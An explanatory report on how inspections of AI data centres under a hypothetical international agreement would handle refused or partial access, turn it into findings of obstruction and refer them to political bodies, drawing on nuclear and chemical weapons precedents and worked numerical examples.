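# Obstructed AI inspections: how they are escalated, and how redacted findings are published

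## What an AI inspection is, and who can carry one out today

An AI inspection is a check by outsiders on whether a company or state is following rules about artificial intelligence. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, read the logs of what those chips ran, test a model, examine how its developer guards it, or interview the people who built it. The idea comes from older fields, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants. As of December 2026, there is no international inspection body for AI, though researchers have drafted proposals for several and some national regulators have some of the necessary powers.

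The *inspectorate* is the body that inspects, and the *inspected party* is the state or company whose sites, models or records it checks. An inspectorate can rarely punish anyone. If the inspected party refuses access, inspectors can record the refusal and report it to a more powerful body. They can also tell the public, usually with much of the detail redacted.

### What inspectors would look at

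Most proposals start with the chips, because inspectors can count them and very few firms make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none leaves unnoticed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out such a visit step by step for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. The operator first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, check that the machines run, and take photographs stamped with time and place. Their report then lists any discrepancies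 and the operator's explanations. The quality of the inspection depends on the paperwork done beforehand, since inspectors need a record of which chips should be in the building.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. For that, inspectors need workload records, the logs of which job ran on which chips and for how long. In the method Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the inspectors test it, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart concede that such a computer is "a tall order". The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. Each day missing from the records adds to the unexplained chip-hours.

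Inspecting a model means testing what it can do and confirming that it is the model the developer uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also discusses having inspectors review the training code and data for prohibited methods. This works only on chips already under monitoring. Security measures matter because the rules a developer has accepted don't bind someone who steals its model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that companies tell their government how they protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, since people can speak to almost any claim a developer makes, including claims that no instrument can check.

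*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and six include *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. The comparison covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, sovereignty and the institutions that would penalise a violation, all of which matter when an inspection is refused.

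Physical inspection is also the part that could begin soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to run continuously. Most of the technical alternatives needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, and they argued that physical access could often substitute for them. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, still describes the tools as unready on 1 December 2026, though this is weak evidence because he is a self-described non-expert. For now, an AI agreement would depend heavily on inspectors getting physical access, so refusing them entry would do more damage than in a regime with many other sensors.

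### Six days out of nine

In an invented case, an agreement requires its parties to declare any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, and one of the declared data centres holds 100,000 advanced chips. Inspectors there ask for nine days of workload records. The operator hands over six days and refuses to show the other three, which it says belong to a military customer.

How much could three days hide? Suppose each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the unexplained capacity is

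$$100{,}000 \times 259{,}200 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The gap could hold half that much compute, or a tenth of a run that the operator would have to declare. It is too small to hide a violation on its own, but it could hide part of one if other weeks or other sites have gaps too. Scher and Thiergart take seriously the possibility that a cheating state would spread a run over many data centres.

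The military customer may be real. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who wants to know only whether a run stayed under the threshold could also learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. An honest operator and a cheating one would both withhold the three days and give the same reason.

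*Obstruction* means refusing, delaying or limiting access that the inspectorate has a right to, or withholding or falsifying what it asks for. Whether the three days count depends on what the agreement promised. Many inspection regimes allow *managed access*, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see, meant to protect legitimate secrets while still answering the compliance question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Instead of simply refusing access, the operator might keep the logs closed but prove that the military customer's chips had too little bandwidth to the outside to join a large training run.

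The inspectors' note that three days are missing is an account of events. A *finding* is a formal decision, made by someone with the authority to make it, that obstruction or a breach has occurred. If the matter stays unresolved, it is formally transferred, by a *referral*, to a *political body*, a group of governments, ministers or legislators that can impose or authorise penalties. The UN Security Council is the best-known example. The inspectors' *full report* goes only to those entitled to read it. Everyone else gets either a *redacted summary*, the public version with protected information removed, or nothing.

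The case raises two problems, and solving one does little to solve the other. Refusing an inspection must have consequences, or operators with something to hide will claim to have a military customer. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He also wants the process to be quick, because a regime that detects a prohibited training run only after the model has been trained and copied gives no warning.

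The other problem is whether outsiders will believe the findings. A foreign legislature, a rival company or a newspaper reader has to judge the dispute from a report with much of the evidence redacted. A government can penalise an operator on grounds that no outsider finds convincing, and governments can also fail to act when everyone else is sure that an operator is hiding something. Daley has a partial remedy for a related difficulty, the secret testing of how easily a monitoring system can be fooled. A panel that has security clearance, or that both sides trust, keeps the methods secret and releases its conclusions with their uncertainty. Inspection reports could be handled in a similar way, with a *cleared reader*, an outsider who may read the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair. Daley admits that none of this helps if the parties distrust the panel.

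### Who does the inspecting

States can inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The parties to a treaty can instead create a new inspectorate, such as the OPCW for the Chemical Weapons Convention, or assign the work to an existing organisation, such as the IAEA for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

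The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, and in April 2026 it invited about sixty people to spend two days searching it for lessons about AI. Two of the resulting papers use the same 99 verification mechanisms, from agreements dated 1959 to 2015, though one counts 33 treaties and the other 31 agreements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty inspect in 26%, and existing outside bodies inspect in 21%. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, combines the two kinds of body and reports a share of 47.4% for multilateral agreements and 4.9% for bilateral treaties.

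They offer two explanations. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat produces findings that are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The second explanation matters more for a disputed refusal, but it is an argument about why states choose institutions, and the percentages do not show whether it is correct. It does seem right in the invented case, because the operator's military excuse is strongest when the inspectors come from a rival state and will take home whatever they learn.

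Institutions also conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when the inspection is adversarial. That may be right, but 13 cases is a small sample. The database also records what agreements provide for, so a right that no state ever uses counts as much as one that inspectors use every week. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

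Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new multilateral organisation modelled on the OPCW, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use site visits as a fallback. Chennery and colleagues would start instead with bilateral agreements, with governments overseeing laboratories, and build the international body in the meantime.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison with arms control is imperfect. First, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, where a chemical inspector may only have to establish whether a substance is present. Second, pay is an obstacle, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.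 Third, AI changes faster. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 largely still work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and the inspection procedures would have to change with them.

The contrast in uses is starker for sarin than it is across arms control as a whole. Daley notes that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Partly for that reason, and partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification regime. This discouraging precedent may be closer to AI than the chemical one.

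### What exists in December 2026

No treaty gives anyone the right to send inspectors into another country's AI data centre, and Belfield's International AI Agency remains a proposal. Within the European Union, the AI Act empowers the Commission to demand documents and evaluate models. The British and American governments test frontier models mainly by agreement with the developers. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that turns the testers away breaks no rule, so its refusal is not obstruction in the sense used above.

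US export control is the closest thing to hardware inspection, since BIS can check where controlled chips have gone. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. They would like accredited private auditors to share the work, but no system for accrediting them exists. BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that covers foreign data centres that cannot or will not give enough information about their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping the chips. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the same rule abolishes the Data Center Validated End-User programme, one of the few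 schemes that required operators to keep chip inventories and report on them.

The United States and China have taken steps toward cooperating on AI, but none amounts to inspection. On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details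 of what they would contain or how they would apply.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The sender decides what to send through an incident channel, and neither government has published anything that would let an official at the other end ask for nine days of records.

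## How refused or limited access becomes a finding of obstruction

Suppose an agreement did let inspectors demand nine days of records, and the operator handed over six. The inspectors would have a complaint, but under older treaties it goes through several steps before it becomes a finding of obstruction. A deadline runs, the inspected party may offer another way of answering, the inspectors record what access they got, and technical staff try to settle the matter.

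### The steps before a finding

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out a procedure for resolving doubts about a state's compliance. A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other state has ten days to reply. The reply must include enough information to answer the doubt and explain how the information does so, which rules out a bare denial. The doubting state can also send its question through the Executive Council, a committee of member governments, with the same ten-day limit. If the answer is still inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, set up a group of experts to examine all the available data and write a factual report. If the doubt remains unresolved after sixty days, the doubting state may request a special session of all the parties.

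It can request a challenge inspection without waiting for any of this. The request must identify the site, the treaty provisions at issue and the information behind the suspicion. Because the request is this specific, the inspected party can't easily claim later that it misunderstood what the inspectors wanted. The Council can cancel a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours, but otherwise the inspection goes ahead.

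After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors must report on the access and cooperation they received as well as on the facts. The Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* adds that they must assess how far this access let them do their job. An AI agreement could usefully copy this. If every report has a section on access, inspectors don't have to make a special decision to accuse anyone, and small refusals are recorded along with large ones. Under the Convention, inspectors must also note in the final report if the inspected state turned away an observer sent by the requesting state.

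The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The Executive Council then considers whether non-compliance occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay part of the cost. The inspectors therefore supply the facts and the Council makes the finding, and the IAEA divides the work in much the same way. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that makes the finding (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*).

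### How long the inspected party can take

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute borrowed much of this procedure for its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and shortened the deadlines.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | The institute's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge another party's concern | No separate deadline | 36 hours |
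| Provide clarification | 10 days | 5 days |
| Open a site to a challenge inspection | At most 108 hours after the inspectors reach the point of entry | 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for the inspection |

The institute reasons that digital developments spread quickly, and it thinks even five days may be too long. It also hopes fast rulings will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, since the draft permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It doesn't estimate how long an honest operator would need to collect the records and get a customer's consent to show them.

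The invented data centre's 100,000 chips perform about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day. If they keep running during the dispute, they will perform $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations by a five-day deadline and $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ by a ten-day deadline, which is a third of the smallest run that the operator would have to declare. A doubting state must wait sixty days before it can take an unresolved case to a special session of all the parties, and in that time the chips could perform $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough for two such runs. A sixty-day step is therefore no use for a site of this size unless someone monitors the chips or switches them off in the meantime.

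The difference in site access is smaller than it appears in the table. The 108 hours apply in full to undeclared sites, where the inspected state has 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and another 72 to argue about where the perimeter runs. At most declared facilities, the inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the pre-entry briefing can last no more than three, which makes about 27 hours, close to the draft treaty's 24. The deadlines also start at different points. The draft's 24 hours begin only after the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so a reluctant member could delay access by far more time than the shorter deadline saves.

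Chemical inspectors have some protection while they wait for access. Starting 12 hours after they arrive in the country, the inspected state must log the vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors take over the monitoring once they reach the perimeter. At a data centre, this monitoring would show whether chips had left, but not what the remaining chips were doing.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, given any constitutional limits on searches and its duties to property owners. To protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they pick at random. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present.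 In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to parts of a site.

The state may not use these rights to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means" of resolving the concern. It must also try to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

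The duty to offer an alternative distinguishes managed access from refusal. Carlson similarly describes a state as refusing cooperation with nuclear inspections when it fails to make good-faith efforts to find another way of meeting the agency's requirements. A major safety problem might justify temporarily keeping inspectors out of a site, but the state must then promptly agree with the agency on how to do the work within that limit. No state had used this provision when Carlson wrote in 2022.

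The list of protective measures would need rewriting for AI. Logging off the computers is a minor precaution at a chemical plant, but inspectors visit a data centre to examine its computers. The restriction on sample analysis is easier to adapt, because inspectors could run a test that reveals only whether a job exceeded the agreed threshold.

INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, under which the agency checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. If a state considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the design documents on the state's premises, and the state keeps them there for later checks. An AI operator could treat workload records the same way.

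The other arrangement concerns military work. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't forbid, such as naval propulsion. It must inform the agency and agree with it on the period or circumstances of the exemption. The agency learns the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. For a data centre, this would mean declaring in advance that a military customer will use a given number of chips between two dates. The operator in the invented case mentioned its customer only when inspectors asked for the logs. The customer may be real, but an advance declaration would have been much easier to believe.

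### Refusal, delay, partial access and false answers

Outright refusal is the easiest kind of obstruction to record. Carlson's examples are a state that won't facilitate a special inspection and one that ignores a Board demand for urgent action. Under INFCIRC/153, a state may also object to a particular inspector and ask for another, but if repeated objections impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

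Delay is harder to judge, since each extension may look reasonable. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a Board resolution, lists five earlier resolutions that called on Iran to cooperate. The first dates from June 2020, and the Board made its finding of non-compliance in June 2025. A fixed deadline sets the date on which a late answer becomes a refusal, though it won't make a reluctant state cooperate.

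Partial access counts as managed access if the inspected party offers another way to answer the inspectors' question, and as obstruction if it offers nothing else or something irrelevant. The inspectors therefore need to record which alternatives each side proposed and why the other side rejected them. Without that record, the people who make the finding can't tell which side was being stubborn.

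Proving that an answer is false takes the longest, because inspectors need independent evidence that contradicts it. The Board accused Iran of cleaning up locations and giving inaccurate explanations, and complained that Iran had never credibly explained uranium particles at undeclared sites. But wrong or missing information can also result from honest mistakes. South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005–8) had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Carlson reports that the Board considered these breaches very serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Poor training, misunderstandings and weak national oversight had contributed to both. Agreements therefore need a way to sort errors. Carlson distinguishes discrepancies, which the state can readily clear up, from anomalies, which could point to diversion of nuclear material to weapons or prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion.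 A large data centre's log would probably contain discrepancies every week, and a regime that treated each one as obstruction would soon be unable to identify the serious ones.

### Settling disputes before they become accusations

The United States and the Soviet Union had no neutral inspectorate to decide between them, so each judged the other's compliance for itself, using satellites, data exchanges and, later, on-site inspections. Each treaty also created a commission where officials from the two sides met to discuss problems, such as the Standing Consultative Commission for the 1972 agreements and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that most of the issues were technical, and that the two sides could resolve them by explaining an ambiguous activity or adjusting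 a procedure. Many early disputes came from vague treaty language, which is a good reason for an AI agreement to define exactly which records inspectors may see.

The commissions also handled more serious cases. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The United States raised the issue in the commission in 1983 and in a State Department compliance report the next year. The Soviet Union replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of the country's periphery that would include the site. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

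Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value. They also point out that the public accusation came soon after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme that conflicted with the same treaty. They add that the accusation helped his administration answer the programme's critics. In their view, such disputes depend more on politics than on technical evidence, and above all on whether both governments still want the treaty. A later dispute, over a Russian cruise missile, went unresolved.

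A commission of engineers might settle a dispute over three missing days of logs in an afternoon if both governments wanted it to, but a government that didn't could use the commission to stall. INFCIRC/153 guards against this in two ways. The Board can demand urgent action from a state even while a dispute procedure is under way. Disputes about the agreement can also go to arbitration, except for a dispute over the Board's finding that it cannot verify compliance.

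### Finding a breach, or finding that compliance cannot be verified

When the steps above fail, the political body needs a standard for its finding. If it required evidence of a breach, an operator that refused all access would be safer than one that showed the inspectors something incriminating, because the evidence may be in the withheld records.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can act if it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, as it would for proven non-compliance. Carlson, drawing on an American history of the negotiations, explains that the negotiators chose this wording because they thought it unlikely that inspectors could ever prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding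 of non-compliance.

It is less clear how much suspicion this requires, and in 2022 Carlson was surprised that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still had no accepted definitions. He argues that the Board can infer diversion only if the evidence makes it more likely than not, which is the usual standard in international fact-finding. Not knowing where some material went isn't enough by itself. But if a state prevents the agency from checking, he thinks the Board doesn't need to reach any conclusion about diversion, because frustrating the agreement is itself a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose.

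The Board's 2025 resolution on Iran fits this reading. The Board found Iran non-compliant because of its many failures to cooperate, without claiming to have proved diversion. In a separate paragraph, it found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a Board resolution from June, repeated the second finding after inspectors had gone a year without access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium.

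By then, "unable to verify" covered a different situation. Iran had stopped inspections of its nuclear sites after Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency acknowledged in November that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but still blamed a lack of cooperation for its inability to rule out diversion. Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring under threat of attack, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The finding is accurate whichever side is right, because it concerns only what inspectors know and doesn't assign blame for what they don't.

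This would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because the tools for checking workloads are still immature and inspectors might often be unable to verify compliance even with an operator's full help. Paragraph 19 offers the inspected party some protection against being blamed for that. It requires the Board to consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

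The institute's draft treaty uses both standards, with different consequences. If its Executive Council determines that a party violated the agreement, the council can call for sanctions or require the party to give up hardware. If the treaty's technical body decides only that current methods can't show what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This requires no proof of wrongdoing, and the operator can't gain computing time by dragging out the dispute. An honest operator could still lose a great deal of money because the inspectors' methods are poor. But because it could switch the chips back on once the doubt was resolved, a lower standard is easier to defend for a shutdown than for sanctions.

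### What a refusal shows

A refusal may be a breach in its own right, but people will also want to know whether the inspected party is hiding a violation. The answer depends on how often innocent parties refuse. Take 1,000 inspected parties and suppose that 10% of them are violating the agreement. Suppose also that 80% of violators refuse a request, and so do 20% of compliant parties, who have secrets of their own. All these numbers are invented. Then 80 of the 100 violators refuse, along with 180 of the 900 compliant parties, and the probability that a party which refuses is a violator is

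$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{80}{260} \approx 31\%.$$

The refusal has tripled the suspicion, but more than two thirds of those who refuse are innocent. Now suppose that managed access gives compliant parties a way to protect their secrets, so that only 5% of them still refuse. That is 45 parties, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{80}{125} = 64\%.$$

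Carlson describes a more-likely-than-not standard for diversion. The refusal alone does not meet that standard in the first case, but it does in the second. Managed access is usually presented as a concession to the inspected party, but it also helps the inspectors by removing the innocent explanation for refusing.

This works only if the alternatives are strict enough that most violators can't safely accept them. The calculation assumes that violators still refuse 80% of the time. If managed access is so loose that half of the violators who would have refused can safely accept it, only 40 refuse and the probability drops to 47%. Worse, 60 violators now pass an inspection, up from 20.

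Compliant parties are more likely to refuse inspection if they fear what it will lead to, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation. If 60% of them refused because they expected an enemy to use the findings against them, a refusal would raise the probability of violation only from 10% to 13%. Iran may be an example. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Iran's refusal since June 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it would have been in peacetime, though the IAEA Board had plenty of other evidence. In November the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, proposed a gradual return to inspection, and he had already told Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. If Iran turned down a credible offer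 of that kind, its refusal would be stronger evidence of concealment than a refusal of full access.

### Classifying the three missing days

In this example, the invented agreement entitles inspectors to workload records and allows managed access, as in chemical weapons inspections. If the operator hands over six days of logs and withholds three, giving a reason, it has provided partial access, which isn't yet obstruction. The inspectors record the gap, and the state hosting the data centre, as the party bound by the agreement, has five days to clarify.

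The state could let inspectors read the three days of logs on the premises, or withhold the logs and offer evidence of the chips' limited bandwidth instead. If that evidence resolves the concern, the inspectors should report that access was limited but the concern was resolved, and nobody needs to make a finding of obstruction. If the inspectors think the alternative is inadequate, the dispute is technical and should go to a consultative commission while the deadline keeps running.

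If the state offers nothing within the five days, or rejects every reasonable proposal without suggesting another, its refusal is obstruction, even if the military customer is real. The state may choose among ways of answering the question to protect its secrets, but it must still answer. False logs would be a worse form of obstruction because they would also cast doubt on the other six days.

The inspectors can report that the state didn't provide records it owed them, and that they can't verify what the chips did for three days. A governing body could accept both statements and find obstruction without deciding what the missing records contain. The evidence wouldn't support a finding that the operator carried out an undeclared training run, because the gap is too small for one.

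## Who can refer obstruction to a political body, and by what vote

A finding of obstruction over the three missing days would carry no penalty by itself. Someone has to refer the case to a body that can impose penalties, and treaties differ on who may do this and how many governments must agree first.

### The nuclear chain

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board tells the state to correct any non-compliance it finds and reports the matter to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* treats the Board's formal finding as a separate step and notes that the last three steps can happen in sequence or at once.

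Most of this is compulsory. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit" the report, so he can't hold it back for diplomatic reasons, and the Board must report any finding of non-compliance. But the Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, so the political argument shifts to that decision. A government that wants to shield a friendly state can say the evidence is incomplete and ask for another report instead of openly opposing a referral. When the Board makes no finding of non-compliance, as with South Korea and Egypt, it has no duty to report the case under Article XII.C. VCDNP (2022), the Vienna research centre that published Carlson's paper, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

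Article III of the Statute also requires the agency to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even without a finding of noncompliance. An AI agreement would need a similar provision, since its inspectors might often know that something is wrong without being able to say that anyone broke a rule.

### Counting votes on a board of 35

According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote. Decisions need a majority of those present and voting, unless the Board has decided that a type of question needs two thirds.

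Suppose 23 members of a 35-member board vote to report a state, three vote against and nine abstain. If abstentions don't count as votes, which is the usual practice, the motion passes by 23 to 3. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council requires two thirds of *all* its members for a decision of substance. Under that rule, the motion would need 24 votes and fail by one. A three-quarters rule would require 27 votes. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the motion.

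Under the IAEA's rule, a government that wants to offend nobody can abstain without affecting the result. When the threshold is a share of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so the accused state only has to persuade nervous governments to abstain.

The IAEA's 35-member Board needs two thirds of its members, or 24, for a quorum, so 12 members can prevent any vote by staying away. If only 24 attend and all of them vote, 13 can make a finding. That finding would be valid, but the accused state could fairly say that most of the Board hadn't voted for it. Requiring 18 votes, a majority of all members, would remove that complaint with little downside.

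A fairly low voting threshold makes sense for a referral, because a referral only brings the case before the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. If the referring body also needed near-unanimity, a state with one powerful ally would be protected at both stages.

### The chemical weapons chain

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives the inspected state more chances to put things right. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which carries out inspections, must tell the Executive Council about any doubt over compliance that it couldn't resolve with the state concerned. It must also report any other problem in doing its work, which would include being denied access. The parties elect the Council's 41 members for two-year terms. The Council consults the state and, where appropriate, asks it to correct the situation by a set date.

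If the Council thinks it must do more, it can inform all the parties, bring the case to the Conference in which they all sit, or recommend measures to the Conference. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency" it must take the case directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council has used its power to make demands of Syria. HSToday reports that it requested a series of measures after expressing concern that Syria had used chemical weapons and denied the OPCW's investigators access.

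If a state misses the Council's deadline, *Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Conference restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation. The article, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the 1993 text, also lets the Conference recommend collective measures when a prohibited activity may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and requires it to bring particularly grave cases to the United Nations.

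No single state can block a decision in the Council or the Conference. The Council needs 28 of its 41 votes for any decision of substance. The Conference tries for consensus first. If that fails, the chairman must postpone the vote for 24 hours and keep seeking consensus, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

A state that thinks the Council is stalling can ask for a special session of the Conference if a third of the members support it, which means 65 of the 193 parties that Wasil and colleagues count. A doubting state usually has to wait sixty days before asking, but not if it considers the matter urgent. The session must normally open within 30 days of the request. A third of the parties can therefore force a hearing, although they can't dictate the result. This distinction is useful for an AI agreement, where the worst outcome may be that nobody puts a case on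 the agenda.

The chain is still slow for a large data centre. On top of the sixty-day wait, the thirty days before the session would be long enough for the invented site's chips to complete another run large enough to require declaration.

### Votes to start an inspection and votes to stop one

If a suspect's allies can vote down an inspection, they may obstruct it before it begins. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the Council can cancel a frivolous, abusive or clearly out-of-scope request within 12 hours, but only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote.

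Other agreements could require a vote to start an inspection. In a council of 41 where every member may vote, the number of governments needed to block an inspection would depend heavily on the voting rule.

| Rule | Members who can prevent the inspection |
|---|---|
| It goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | 31 |
| A majority of all members must approve it | 21 |
| Two thirds of all members must approve it | 14 |
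| All members must approve it | 1 |

In the first row, blocking the inspection requires 31 governments to vote against it within half a day. In the second and third rows, governments only have to withhold their support. Members who are absent, undecided or waiting for instructions from home therefore help the inspection under the first rule and the suspect under the others.

The Convention's rule protects inspections a little more than the table shows. If the requesting state and the inspected state both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least nine of those members don't vote to stop it.

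The Convention does not allow the Council's deliberations to delay an inspection. Under a rule that requires approval, however, the suspect benefits each time a meeting is postponed, unless the agreement sets a deadline for the vote.

A stopping rule may invite harassment, since a rival could demand inspections just to look around or to disrupt a competitor's work. The Convention's protections against this are the grounds for refusal, managed access and the possibility of charging an abusive requester for the inspection. These may be too weak for AI, where a short visit to a leading laboratory could be worth a great deal to a competitor. An annual limit on requests would be better than a high voting threshold, because it would restrict abuse without letting the suspect's allies block a justified request.

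### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets up an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Article X requires the Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself or of an ally.

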